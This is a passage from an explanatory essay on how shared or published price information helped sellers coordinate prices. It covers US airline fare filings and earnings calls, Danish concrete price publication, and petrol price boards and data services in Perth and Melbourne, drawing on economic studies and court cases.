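The initial fall in prices suggests that the airlines had been coordinating and became more careful under investigation, when any odd filing might be used as evidence in court. By the spring of 1994 they had assurances in writing about what they could safely do. They may have learned to coordinate through weekend increases and real discounts, although the method can't be determined from prices and ticket numbers.

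Stronger demand probably doesn't explain the later increase, since it would normally have raised ticket sales too. But Miller's comparison depends on the two groups of markets otherwise moving alike. A temporary fare war in those loss-making years could have produced a similar pattern if it hit the affected markets harder.

### American's travel dates

In the speech *Transportation Update*, McDonald (2004), one of the Department's senior antitrust officials, said the Department monitored the airlines' pricing throughout the decree. On 6 August 2004, four days before the second decree was due to expire, the Department asked the court to hold American in civil contempt for violating that decree.

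The dispute concerned a fare that passengers had to book further ahead than before. A stricter booking rule works like a price increase, because people who book late have to buy a more expensive ticket. American had set a first travel date in the future, so the stricter rule did not apply to current travel. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004) argued that this date meant little or nothing to consumers. But it greatly reduced American's risk of losing passengers to airlines that had not adopted the rule. The travel date therefore served much the same purpose as the banned first ticket date. The Department had foreseen this substitution in 1994, when it explained that the ban on sharing planned fares also covered travel dates used to coordinate.

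American settled without admitting a violation and paid $3 million, which included the cost of the investigation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) barred it for seven years from using travel dates to start or match a fare increase. The order also barred it from using travel dates to start or extend a "cross market initiative", which is a lower fare on a route important to a rival, offered because the rival had discounted or had failed to match an increase. American could still retaliate with lower fares, and it could use travel dates for seasons, holidays and special events.

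The order defined fare increases to include only changes that American should have known would lose it ticket sales unless other airlines matched them. This definition fits the problem closely, because an airline has little reason to make such a change unless it expects its rivals to follow.

### "Capacity discipline" on earnings calls

Airlines can also keep fares high by offering fewer seats. In the years after the decrees expired, their executives often spoke of "capacity discipline", which roughly means limiting seats even when demand would support more. They did so on quarterly earnings calls, where a company's managers discuss its results with analysts and reporters, and rivals could listen too.

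In July 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Justice was investigating whether American, Delta, Southwest and United had colluded to limit seats. The airlines confirmed that the Department had demanded documents. Passengers sued the four airlines that year, alleging that they had agreed between January 2009 and mid-2015 to limit the growth of domestic capacity to raise fares (*In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023).

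PYMNTS (2018) reported that Southwest settled for $15 million and promised to help the passengers with their case against the other airlines. American settled for $45 million, according to the penalty database of Good Jobs First. Both denied wrongdoing. According to AviTrader, American said it had "dramatically increased" its domestic capacity over the period and that fares had fallen to a near all-time low.

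Delta and United continued to contest the case. Delta said it had always set its capacity independently, according to Insurance Journal (2023), and United called the conduct "perfectly rational Economics 101". In September 2023 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to decide the case in their favour without a trial. She wrote that the airlines had "engaged admittedly and openly in the practice of capacity discipline", as quoted by Aviacionaldia (2023), and that the passengers had a "fair amount" of circumstantial evidence of a conspiracy. The ruling meant only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial. Two years later she refused the airlines an immediate appeal, according to MLex's *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over domestic airfare* (2025). Ten years after the first suits, the court had still not decided whether the two airlines had conspired.

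*Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (2021) provides the best evidence on whether the calls mattered. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden collected 520 transcripts of calls by 11 airlines from late 2002 to 2016 and marked those that mentioned capacity discipline or expressed the same idea. The idea appeared in 41 per cent of calls by the legacy airlines, the older network carriers such as American, Delta and United. It appeared in only 7 per cent of Southwest's calls, although Southwest was a defendant.

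Some of these statements were close to proposals. In 2008 Alaska Airlines told listeners that all carriers needed to reduce capacity. It said it would make some cuts itself, "see what happens competitively", and reverse them if it lost ground. Others were ambiguous, such as American's 2017 promise to match its capacity to expected demand. The economists also counted the ambiguous statements, which should make any effect of real signalling harder to find.

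They then looked at how many seats each airline offered on each route each month. An airline offered 2.02 per cent fewer seats on routes where at least two legacy airlines competed and all of them had discussed capacity discipline on their previous calls. For the average legacy airline on a route, that is about 235 seats a month, or one or two flights. Fares also tended to be higher after such calls.

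Aryal and colleagues tested the simplest innocent explanation, that the airlines expected weak demand, told their investors they would cut seats, and did so. They looked at cases where coordination was impossible or incomplete. Legacy airlines did not cut seats on routes they served alone, or when either only one of them or all but one had talked about capacity discipline. An airline that was just informing its investors should have cut seats in those cases too.

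An airline that had not mentioned capacity discipline did not cut its seats on a route even when all its legacy rivals there had mentioned it. This counts against a second possible explanation, that the airlines learned about demand from each other's calls and adjusted independently. If the calls had mainly carried useful news about demand, the silent airline should have responded too.

Two other results are harder to reconcile with coordination among the legacy airlines. On routes that low-cost airlines also served, the low-cost airlines offered about 2 to 3 per cent fewer seats after the legacy airlines' calls, although they rarely spoke of capacity discipline themselves. They may have followed the legacy airlines, or something else may have reduced all the airlines' seats on those routes. The economists also tested whether future calls predicted current seats, and found that seats were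 about 0.7 per cent higher just before the airlines talked. They considered this reassuring, but a statistically significant result in such a test is normally a warning. Part of the later reduction may just have been a return to normal.

### Did the signalling move?

If the Department's account was right, the 2004 action is the clearest example of an airline replacing one signal with another. American used the same database and the same kind of filing, and changed only the type of date. The evidence for a move from fare filings to earnings calls is much weaker. The alleged conspiracy over seats began more than four years after the second decree expired, and neither the lawsuits nor the study of the calls measured whether airlines talked more about capacity because they could say less through ATP.

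Airlines could bargain route by route through ATP. Earnings calls take place once a quarter and rarely mention a route, so they are a poor way to trade one discount for another, but they may be good enough for reaching a simple understanding that no airline will add many seats.

The airlines had other reasons to hold back, too. United and Delta had emerged from bankruptcy in 2006 and 2007, and investors presumably wanted them to avoid unprofitable growth. Several large airlines also merged during the period, which would have made tacit coordination easier even if their executives had said nothing. The study of earnings calls still gives some reason to think that vague public statements can help competitors coordinate, contrary to what the Department assumed in 1994.

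ATP, now called ATPCO, is back in court. In November 2026, two ticket buyers sued Delta, United, American, Alaska, JetBlue, Southwest and others in Seattle. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* reports that the buyers allege the airlines kept fares high by using ATPCO's rebuilt data hub to share confidential information about dynamic pricing, in which fares change continually with demand.

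## Why did Danish concrete prices rise after the government published them?

Danish concrete makers had no system for reading each other's prices, like the one the US airlines owned, until the government built one. In October 1993 Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, decided to collect the prices that builders actually paid for concrete and publish each plant's prices in its newsletter. It expected builders to shop around and prices to fall. Within a year the published prices had risen by 15 to 20 per cent, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. In the main account of the case, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, the Danish economists Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) concluded that the Council had unwittingly helped the sellers to compete less.

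### Few sellers and secret discounts

Ready-mixed concrete, made from cement, gravel, sand and water, keeps for only about two hours, so plants rarely deliver it further than twenty miles. Denmark had 115 plants, but usually fewer than five could serve any one building site. Two companies had plants across the country: Unicon, with 43 per cent of the market in 1989, and 4K, with 11 per cent in 1987. Unicon belonged to Denmark's only cement producer, which also supplied Unicon's rivals with their main raw material.

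Concrete of a given strength is much the same from any plant, so sellers compete mainly on price. Their list prices were public and seldom changed, and those of Unicon and 4K were almost identical. The discounts were secret and large. They averaged 25 to 31 per cent of the list price, depending on the grade, and reached 38 per cent around Aarhus. Unicon and 4K typically had the highest list prices and gave the largest discounts.

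On Stigler's theory, these secret discounts were holding prices down, but the Council saw the secrecy as the problem. According to Overgaard and Møllgaard, the Council worried that some builders were paying too much while others got the discounts. The Competition Act of 1990 required the Council to promote competition through "the largest possible transparency". The Act did not ban price agreements outright, and publication was the Council's main tool against weak competition.

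### What the Council printed

The Council sampled invoices from 18 plants: seven in and around Copenhagen, six in the Aarhus region and five in Northern Jutland. It covered two grades, a weaker concrete for house foundations and a stronger one for staircases. For each plant and grade, it published the list price, the average price paid, and the average of the five lowest prices. The last figure was probably the most useful to a rival, because a few deep discounts can have little effect on an overall average.

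In 1994 the figures covered the first month of each quarter and came out about three months later. The Council published January's prices on 8 April and April's on 5 July.

The national average price of the two grades rose 19 per cent between January and October 1994 and then levelled off. Most of the increase came from Aarhus, where Albaek and colleagues closely studied four plants. Unicon and 4K each had one in the city, about two kilometres apart. The other two, 25 and 40 kilometres away, both belonged to a third company, so there were three independent sellers.

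| Invoices from | Figures that sellers could have read | Prices at the four Aarhus plants |
|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | None | Up to 30 per cent away from the group's average |
| April 1994 | January's, from 8 April | Lowest prices roughly unchanged, average prices slightly higher |
| July 1994 | January's and April's | 20 to 25 per cent higher than in April |
| Late 1995 | Nearly two years of figures | Still near the July 1994 level, and within about 2 to 4 per cent of the group's average |

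The timing fits the economists' explanation. Sellers had almost no chance to use January's figures when they set their April prices, and some April invoices came from contracts they had signed earlier. By July they had seen two sets of figures. The lowest prices also moved up towards the average, which means the plants had stopped giving their largest discounts.

Price convergence on its own is weak evidence of coordination, since well-informed builders would also force plants to charge similar prices. But competition for those builders should have made the expensive plants lower their prices, whereas in Aarhus the cheap plants raised theirs.

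### Was it a building boom?

Recovering demand probably does not explain the price rise, because growing demand normally raises prices when plants are running out of capacity, and these plants were not. Danish construction had been in a deep recession until the summer of 1993, and concrete output in 1994 was almost 20 per cent higher than the year before. But in 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent above its 1994 level, the industry had used only about 41 per cent of its production capacity and 62 per cent of its delivery capacity. Capacity had not shrunk much since, so these figures imply that in 1994 plants ran at little more than a quarter of capacity and lorries at about 40 per cent. Annual averages can hide a few busy weeks, but the large firms could have moved lorries in from other regions.

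Costs explain even less. Wages and energy prices hardly changed from 1993 to 1994, and the price of cement fell.

Construction and unemployment data do not point to a local boom large enough to have raised prices in Aarhus by a fifth in three months. In the *Supplementary Materials* to their article, Albaek and colleagues compared the county with the whole country. Between the first and second quarters of 1994, the floor area on which builders started work rose by about 75 per cent nationally but only 23 per cent in Aarhus. Unemployment among construction workers fell slightly faster in Aarhus in that quarter, but the difference disappeared in the next.

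### What the missing data could hide

Only the economists' January 1994 prices, and arguably those from April, predated the first publication. The Council held some earlier data but refused to share them because it had not collected them for publication. No public figures existed for regions where the Council did not publish prices, so the economists could not make the kind of comparison that Miller later made for airline routes.

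Prices in January 1994 may therefore have been unusually low. If the sellers had been fighting a price war during the recession and ended it as demand recovered, prices would have jumped and discounts would have shrunk even if nobody had read the newsletter. Spare capacity doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show why a price war ends.

The best evidence against this explanation is what happened to the grades whose prices the Council did not publish. In a working paper of the same title, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report that the prices of various other grades rose only in line with the general price level. The same plants made these grades from the same materials, so a recovery in demand or the end of a price war should have raised their prices too. The comparison also makes it less likely that sellers had simply shifted their discounts from the published grades to the others,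 because the other prices should then have fallen.

Sellers could also have moved discounts to months that the Council didn't sample. A plant could have charged the high price in April and July and cut it in May, so the published figures would have exaggerated what builders paid over the year. But in 1995 the Council sampled March, June and November, and prices were still at the new level.

The small sample is a more serious limit. The four Aarhus plants carried about 60 per cent of the weight in the national index. An increase of 20 to 25 per cent there accounts for 12 to 15 points of the index's 19-percentage-point rise. Prices in Copenhagen and Northern Jutland rose much less. The national increase therefore came largely from three sellers around Aarhus, and the sample left out at least one other local competitor.

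Albaek and colleagues argue that the regional differences support their case. The Council sampled only half the plants in the Copenhagen region, so the published figures left out many competing sellers. In Northern Jutland the sampled plants were far apart and may have competed little even before publication. Aarhus was the only region where the figures covered nearly all the sellers competing for the same builders. This regional pattern is what Stigler's theory would predict, but the economists offered the explanation after seeing the prices, and three regions are too few to test it.

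Publication may also have raised prices without any coordination. A plant that gives one builder 38 per cent off may have to give others the same discount once they can see that somebody paid so little. It might then refuse large discounts to everyone, whatever its rivals do. That would explain why the deepest discounts disappeared, but it explains less well why Unicon and 4K, two kilometres apart, both raised their prices by about a quarter. Each could have won customers from the other by raising its prices less.

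The most likely explanation is still that publication made it easier for sellers to coordinate, and the evidence from the unpublished grades strengthens it considerably. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of US railways, which found that grain freight rates rose after Congress required railways to disclose the terms of individual contracts. But we cannot tell from the concrete prices whether the sellers only read the newsletter or also talked to each other.

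### Why sellers could trust the figures

The sellers' trade association told the economists that it received no reports of members' selling prices, though one might expect the sellers to have collected price data through the association if the data were so valuable to them.

Such reports would have been hard to believe. A plant that secretly gives 35 per cent off has good reason to report 25 per cent, so that its rivals keep their prices up while it takes their customers. The rivals know this and would doubt or ignore the report. The association could have audited its members' invoices, but that would have been expensive, and the Council would probably have objected to competitors pooling their prices.

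The Council removed both obstacles, because it took the prices from actual invoices and because a government scheme to help buyers did not look like a cartel. Overgaard and Møllgaard argue more generally that a government agency is about the best publisher for sellers who want to coordinate, since it can compel firms to report and prosecute those that lie. Such checks make a price list reliable for competitors as well as buyers.

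### Why old figures were enough

A discount could take five months to appear in the published figures. One that began in February would first appear in April's invoices, whose prices the Council published in July.

Before 1994, a concrete maker might never have learned of a rival's discount. Once the government published prices, a seller considering a large discount in February had to expect its rivals to see it by July and respond. The delay of a few months gave it little protection, because firms rarely entered or left the industry and the seller would face the same two or three competitors for years.

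The delay did more harm to builders than to rival plants. In July, a builder could read what a plant had charged in April but could not buy at that price. The figure might help the builder bargain or decide which plant to call first, but the plant could answer that its prices had gone up. Rival plants needed to know how their competitors had behaved, and they could still learn that from old prices.

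### The end of publication, and British cement

The Council published its last figures in April 1996 and formally ended the scheme that December. It acknowledged that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together "solely by an increase in the actual price". A new competition law in 1997 dropped the goal of transparency. In its review *Prissignalering og prisgennemsigtighed* (2019), the Danish authority, Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, accepts that publication had worked against the law's purpose, but the review relies on the 1997 study and adds no new evidence. The end of the scheme could have helped test whether publication had raised prices, since they should then have fallen once discounts were secret again. The Council kept collecting prices from Unicon and 4K for a time but did not publish them.

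British authorities later reduced the information available in a similar market. In January 2014 the UK's Competition Commission found that coordination was keeping cement prices up, costing customers at least £30 million a year, according to KHL's *UK cement market to be broken up* (2014). The Commission was concerned partly about the letters producers sent to all their customers announcing price increases. *Analysis of price announcements for bulk cement (CEM I)*, a working paper from its inquiry, lists the letters that the four largest producers sent from 2005 to 2012. Within a single week in June 2008, all four announced increases of £3.40 to £4.00 a tonne for 1 August. Most of them received each other's letters because they also bought cement from each other.

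The producers said that customers needed notice to plan their budgets and that the letters only opened negotiations. The second point was partly right, because average prices nearly always rose after a letter, but generally by less than announced. Rivals could still learn from a letter what increase its sender was aiming for, so it could work much like a non-binding price signal.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *The Price Announcement Order 2016* banned these general letters. A supplier that announces a price change must now write to each customer separately and state that customer's last price and any proposed new price. Customers still get their warning, but a rival that buys cement learns only its own terms. The Authority's *The Cement Market Data Order 2016* restricted data on production and sales volumes. A producer may not publish its own figures until they are five years old.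 Trade associations may receive only totals for at least three producers, which an independent third party compiles and withholds for at least three months. The Danish case supports the much longer delay for individual figures, since three-month-old prices from individual plants were recent enough for coordination in Aarhus.

Sharing even indirect data can breach such rules. The authority later wrote to the producer Hanson about three breaches, according to Scottish Construction Now's *CMA writes to Hanson UK on breaches of the Cement Market Data Order*. Hanson had mistakenly sent its trade association details of a subscription payment that could have been used to estimate its volumes. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Aggregates, cement and ready-mix concrete market investigation*, the Commission had also required Lafarge Tarmac to sell a cement plant to a new competitor,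 so any later fall in prices could not be attributed to the limits on information alone.

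## How did Perth's petrol retailers learn to coordinate on a public price board?

In January 2001, the state government of Western Australia launched a price board called FuelWatch. It has let petrol retailers in Perth, the state capital, see each other's prices a day in advance, whereas Danish concrete makers got such information months late. Between 2009 and 2012, BP, the largest retailer, led its rivals to a fixed weekly pattern of prices, and margins rose.

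### Tomorrow's prices at 2:30 p.m.

Retailers must file the next day's price for every station by 2 p.m., according to Consumer Protection WA's official guide, *FuelWatch and fuel prices*. FuelWatch publishes all the prices by 2:30 p.m., and each station must charge its filed price for 24 hours from 6 a.m. the next day. The filed prices are therefore binding announcements, unlike the airlines' ticket dates. In 2026 the state fined a station $1,000 for charging more than it had filed, according to Consumer Protection WA's *FuelWatch breach triggers fine for Geraldton fuel station*.

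The government wanted to help drivers choose both where and when to buy. A driver who sees on Wednesday afternoon that prices will jump on Thursday can fill up that evening. The WA Department of Commerce's *FuelWatch keeps dollars in your bank, not in your tank* also expresses the hope that informed drivers would push prices down.

The retailers BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths, Mobil and Gull all argued against FuelWatch in a 2007 inquiry, and Martin (2008) took this as a sign that the scheme was lowering prices. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition authority, had long suspected that it raised them. But when the ACCC compared Perth with the eastern capitals, it found that Perth's relative margin had dropped by 1.9 cents a litre after FuelWatch began.

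The economist Don Harding disputed this result in *FuelWatch* (Harding 2008). The ACCC would not release its data, so he copied the figures from a graph in its report. He adjusted the margins for changes in fuel prices and allowed for a separate shift in May 2000, around the time of a large tax reform. The estimated drop was then only 0.29 cents (in 1998 prices), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a drop of 1.01 cents to a rise of 0.43. In a second paper, *FoolWatch*, he concluded that the arrival of the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths had lowered Perth's prices, and that the FuelWatch scheme had either had no effect or raised them slightly.

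A Senate committee examined these studies in 2008 because the federal government wanted to extend the scheme nationwide. In *FuelWatch in Western Australia* (Parliament of Australia, 2008), the committee called the dispute an inconclusive "battle of the models" but still expected extending the scheme to lower prices modestly. The Senate rejected the bill for a national scheme that December, according to the Centre for Independent Studies.

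The committee also believed that Perth's weekly price cycle had disappeared. It was writing during an oil price shock that had interrupted the cycle, and BP restarted the cycle six months later.

### Price cycles without coordination

Petrol prices in many cities jump together and then fall in small steps. Economists usually explain this as an Edgeworth cycle, in which retailers undercut each other until the price is close to cost, and then each waits for another to raise it first. Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, found that this theory described Perth's prices well before and after FuelWatch began. A price cycle on its own is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

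In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) looked for changes within the cycle. They used FuelWatch's record of every station's daily price from 2001 to 2015, which covers about 1.6 million prices from 687 stations. They estimated margins using the wholesale price at Perth's fuel terminals. BP ran 22 per cent of the stations, Caltex and Coles 16 per cent each, and Woolworths 14 per cent.

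Before April 2009, prices could jump on any day of the week, and the average cycle lasted from 7 to 35 days. Afterwards, nearly all jumps came on a Thursday, and most of the large retailers' stations then cut their prices by exactly 2 cents a day until the next jump.

### BP's signals and experiments

The cycle broke down three times between 2004 and 2009, and BP restarted it each time. In April 2009, BP raised prices across its whole network on a Wednesday and its rivals followed on Thursday. This pattern repeated weekly until August, when Caltex moved its increase to Friday and the other rivals did the same. BP kept raising its prices on Wednesdays, which left its stations 10 to 15 per cent more expensive than its rivals' for two days a week. After four months it gave up and joined the others on Fridays. The cycle then became erratic because nobody was leading it.

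In March 2010 BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The following week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths raised theirs on Thursday, while BP went back to raising prices at some of its stations on Wednesday, ahead of its rivals. Byrne and de Roos interpret the one-week change as a signal that BP wanted its rivals to settle on Thursday for their increases.

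They interpret six later weeks, when BP skipped its Wednesday increase, as tests of whether the others would raise prices on Thursday without BP going first. The first came about ten weeks after the signal. BP raised prices at 40 stations that Thursday and Caltex at 33, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. BP returned to Wednesdays the next week. When it tried twice more in 2011, Coles and Woolworths moved on Thursday too. After three more trials in 2012, BP stopped leading on Wednesdays altogether that August. From then on, the large retailers all filed their Thursday increases at the same time, before any of them could see the others' filings.

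The 2-cent step developed in much the same way. BP tried it from April to June 2009, found that Caltex and Woolworths were willing to copy it, and resumed it in March 2010. A month later, each large retailer was cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day at between 55 and 68 per cent of its stations. By January 2012, the share was 67 per cent for Caltex and about 90 per cent for the other three.

The average margin was 4.85 cents before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. BP controlled much of the increase through its Wednesday price. In at least 90 per cent of weeks, the median station of each large rival matched that price exactly on Thursday. BP's margin at its leading stations rose from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012.

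After BP stopped leading, the retailers had to guess each other's Thursday price, but Thursday margins still rose, from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015. About nine in ten of their stations came within 2 cents of the median. A station that had priced 2 cents too high usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday, which brought it back in line with the others, so it lost sales for only one day. Stations were three times as likely to be 1 or 2 cents above the median as below it.

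### One week of prices

In this invented week, the wholesale price stays at 120 cents and a few BP stations lead the increase.

| Day | BP's leading stations | All other stations | Margin at the other stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 137 | 125 | 5 |
| Thursday | 137 | 137 | 17 |
| Friday | 135 | 135 | 15 |
| Saturday | 133 | 133 | 13 |
| Sunday | 131 | 131 | 11 |
| Monday | 129 | 129 | 9 |
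| Tuesday | 127 | 127 | 7 |
| Wednesday | 137 | 125 | 5 |

Thursday is the focal day for price jumps, and 2 cents is the focal size of the daily cuts that follow. Retailers that expect both need only Thursday's price to know what every station should charge through the next Wednesday. If BP leads with 138 cents a litre instead of 137 and the others follow, every retailer's margin is a cent a litre higher for the whole week.

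The pattern also makes deviations obvious. Suppose Woolworths ignores BP's lead and files 123 for Thursday. By 2:30 p.m. on Wednesday, its rivals can see that it will undercut them by 14 cents. They cannot change their Thursday prices, but they can respond in the filings due at 2 p.m. on Thursday, so Woolworths has the low price to itself for only one day. Even a 3-cent cut, which might have been ordinary competition in the old cycle, now stands out because it is a cent more than the pattern's usual cut.

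In late May 2015, Caltex stopped raising its prices on Thursdays and switched to Tuesdays the following week. *Startup Search Costs* (Byrne and de Roos, 2018) reports three weeks of disorder, in which margins averaged about 7 cents instead of 10, before the other large retailers also moved to Tuesdays. They had taken more than three years to establish the original pattern. As of June 2026, the state's guide listed Wednesday as the day prices jump, so the focal day has moved at least once more.

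Far more drivers compared prices after the 2015 price war, but they did not noticeably weaken the coordination. Average daily visits to the FuelWatch website rose from about 14,000 in the year before the war to 24,000 in the year after, mostly because of new users, yet margins returned to about 10 cents.

### The cost of going first

A Perth station that raises its price has to keep it there all day, whereas a station that can change its price at any time can drop it by lunchtime if nobody follows. BP's four months of leading alone in 2009 must therefore have been expensive. In a study of eight Perth stations, Wang (2009) estimated that a station raising its price by 1 per cent would lose about 6 per cent of its sales if its nearest competitor was 4.2 kilometres away, and 19 per cent if the competitor was right next to it. If drivers respond to a larger difference at the same rate, charging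 10 per cent more would lose the first station roughly 45 per cent of its sales and the second more than 80 per cent.

The price board made it less costly for BP to lead price increases. FuelWatch published Wednesday's prices on Tuesday afternoon, so rivals had nearly a day to study BP's increase before they filed their own prices for Thursday. They could see an increase at a dozen stations as easily as one across the whole network, and in January 2011 BP led with only 12 to 16 stations. That year it also began changing the leading stations every four weeks and spreading them across the city, so no single station became known for high prices.

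The one-day hold also made BP's signal believable to rivals, because BP had to sell at the price it filed and lost customers while it did.

Simultaneous filing became the bigger risk once BP wanted to stop leading. If no retailer led on Wednesday, one that raised its price on Thursday could be stuck for 24 hours with a higher price than its rivals, as nearly happened to BP and Caltex in the first experiment. Testing the other retailers for a week at a time limited that risk. Once Thursday had become a reliable focal day, no retailer had to raise its price before the others.

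Because Perth's retailers filed prices once a day, they also did not have to coordinate on what time of day to change them. Byrne thinks this is why Perth settled on its new pattern faster and more smoothly than Melbourne did, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Rules about the timing of price changes, such as Germany's noon rule, may thus affect how easily retailers coordinate as well as how easily drivers shop around.

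### Coordination, common costs or phone calls?

In an Edgeworth cycle, prices jump because they have fallen almost to cost. Perth's prices fell that far before 2010, but afterwards they jumped every Thursday, however far above cost they still were. This is the best evidence that the cycle was no longer an ordinary one. Byrne wrote in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit (2017) that the margin at the bottom of the cycle had risen from 0.71 to 5.73 cents.

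However, *Gasoline Price Cycles Under Discrete Time Pricing* points out that retailers in Western Australia change their prices almost every day, which limits how well the standard theory applies there. Prices that depart from the theory are therefore not necessarily coordinated. The individual weeks in which BP changed its behaviour and its rivals responded are stronger evidence of coordination, and Byrne and de Roos found that neither wholesale costs nor wider economic shocks predicted their timing.

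Wholesale costs, which retailers share, cannot explain the rise in margins because margins already exclude them. But other costs may have grown, and petrol margins were rising across Australia, so Byrne and de Roos compared Perth with other cities. After March 2010, Perth's margin rose by 3.49 cents more than theirs. That estimate uses the previous eleven months as its baseline. Those months followed an oil shock and included the dispute between BP and Caltex. With data going back to 2003, the extra increase was only 1.00 cent.

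Estimates of what drivers lost vary widely. Byrne's article estimated that someone who fills a 70-litre tank twice a month lost about $120 a year, based on a transfer of 7 cents a litre. The comparison with other cities implies a loss of between $17 and $59. That comparison may understate the effect of coordination in Perth, because the large retailers in the other cities were privately sharing prices.

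A predictable jump can also save drivers money, since they can learn to avoid the expensive day. Noel (2019), in *Calendar synchronization of gasoline price increases*, found that drivers in the markets he studied spent less when prices jumped on the same weekday than they would have with irregular cycles. In Perth these savings probably offset only part of the increase, since Byrne and de Roos still found an extra rise of 2.66 cents when they gave more weight to days when people bought more petrol.

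Direct communication between the retailers is harder to rule out. The economist David Rahman, who discussed an early version of the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, thought the change in 2010 was too sudden for gradual learning and suspected some communication, though he noted that BP itself had changed gradually (Rahman 2016). Byrne and de Roos concede that they cannot exclude phone calls. The failed experiment in 2010 counts somewhat against a full agreement, since Coles and Woolworths would presumably have known what to do that Thursday. But nobody has published internal documents that show what BP intended, and a few calls could have supplemented the signals.

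The study also does not measure how much FuelWatch itself contributed. FuelWatch had existed for eight years before the retailers settled on Thursdays, so publishing prices was not enough on its own. BP's size and its history of restarting the cycle probably mattered too.

### A public record of the coordination

FuelWatch also supplied the data that exposed the pattern. Anyone can download its prices, and Byrne, Nah and Xue's *Australia Has the World's Best Petrol Price Data* describes how researchers can use them. Data on the eastern cities were much harder to get. They belonged to a private company, Informed Sources, which gave them to some academics and refused others. The ACCC's chairman said his agency had needed new legal powers to obtain evidence from the company.

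Only a long, detailed price record could have revealed what BP did. Monthly averages would have shown the higher margins but hidden the one-week signal in March 2010, and a single year of daily prices would have missed most of the transition. Byrne argued that competition authorities could monitor such data for price leadership and experiments, and so catch coordination as it forms. He and de Roos presented their own findings in late 2016, more than four years after BP's last experiment.

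In 2017 the ACCC opposed BP's plan to buy Woolworths' petrol stations, after analysing the prices of all the major retailers. Its chairman predicted that the purchase would make price jumps "quicker, larger and more coordinated", according to AACS's *ACCC to oppose BP's acquisition of Woolworths service stations* (2017).

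## What happened when Melbourne's petrol retailers shared prices among themselves?

Melbourne had no public price board like Perth's, where drivers could look up every price that the retailers saw. Its large retailers subscribed to Informed Sources, a private data service that showed them one another's prices but gave drivers very little of that data. Melbourne's retailers also learned to coordinate, but it took about five years and several price wars. In 2015 the ACCC settled a case against the service on terms it expected to lower prices, but margins rose.

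### A price list for sellers

Informed Sources started by sending people to drive around and write down pump prices. By the time of the case, BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven were sending it their prices automatically every 15 or 30 minutes. In return, each could see every other subscriber's price at every station. The five set prices at more than two thirds of Australia's stations. Informed Sources still used its "price spotters" to cover stations outside the service. Motorists got updates only twice a day, and only for some areas.

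A station manager can see the price across the road for free, so the price-sharing service mattered more for stations on the far side of the city. A retailer that raised its price at a single remote station could be confident that its rivals' head offices would know within half an hour.

In August 2014 the ACCC sued Informed Sources and the five retailers, alleging that a retailer could use the service to propose a price increase and watch how the others responded. If too few followed, the retailer could quickly withdraw the increase and punish those that had not accepted it. The ACCC's chairman called the service a "near real-time communication device" and said that one extra cent a litre would cost Australians about $190 million a year. At the time, the law covered only contracts, arrangements and understandings likely to lessen competition substantially, though Parliament has since widened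 it. The parties settled before a trial, so no court decided whether the retailers had broken the law.

### Proposing a price at one remote station

The allegation resembles the US government's case against the airlines, except that petrol retailers have no ticket dates, so they can only make a proposal by charging a real price. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) shows how little this can cost a retailer. The Melbourne data in the case were confidential, so the paper uses data from Sydney, where the same five retailers could follow each other's prices on FuelCheck, a government price board that opened in 2016.

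Before prices jumped across Sydney, a retailer would often raise the price at one or two stations for a few hours, which the economists call a "flare". The flares in April 2017 went as follows.

| Time | Retailer | Stations raised | Price (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April, 10 a.m. | Woolworths | 1 | 137.9 |
| 4 April, 11 a.m. | Woolworths | 2 more | 137.9 |
| 4 April, 2 p.m. | Caltex | 1 | 137.9 |
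| 5 April, 1 p.m. | Caltex | 1, for three hours | 133.9 |
| 6 April, 11 a.m. | BP | 1 | 137.9 |
| 6 April, noon | BP | 16 | 137.9 |
| 6 April, noon | BP | 1 | 139.9 |
| 6 April, 1 p.m. | Woolworths | 7 | 139.9 |
| 6 April, 2 p.m. | Caltex | 8 | 139.9 |

Hundreds of stations then raised their prices to 139.9 cents per litre. Five of the six stations that had signalled before the jump were in remote suburbs, where few drivers would notice.

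A flare is a binding price signal, because drivers can buy at that price. But charging a high price at one suburban station for three hours costs a large chain almost nothing. The economists read Caltex's 133.9 as a counterproposal and BP's lone 139.9 as a late, higher offer that the others accepted. Woolworths and Caltex were probably watching individual stations closely, since they copied one BP station rather than the 16 others.

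The economists picked this single episode as an illustration, and it comes from another city, after the case had ended. Drivers could read FuelCheck too, so the episode suggests that retailers don't need a private channel to signal this way. The economists had themselves worked on the Informed Sources case, Byrne, Grinberg and Marx for the ACCC and de Roos for 7-Eleven.

### Bargaining over hours

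*Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) uses hourly prices at individual stations to trace how Melbourne's retailers came to use flares. The study covers 2007 to 2013, and UNSW BusinessThink reported the details from a talk Byrne gave on it.

In 2007 the retailers raised their prices every Wednesday, as they had since 2005. Since everyone knew the day, they bargained over what time each would raise its prices. Coles and BP went first and let smaller rivals, particularly Woolworths, follow a few hours later and pick up customers in the meantime. The delay rewarded those rivals for going along with the increase.

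A hypothetical example shows when a delay is worth having. A small retailer normally sells 10,000 litres an hour, but it sells 40,000 an hour while its rivals have raised their prices and it has not.

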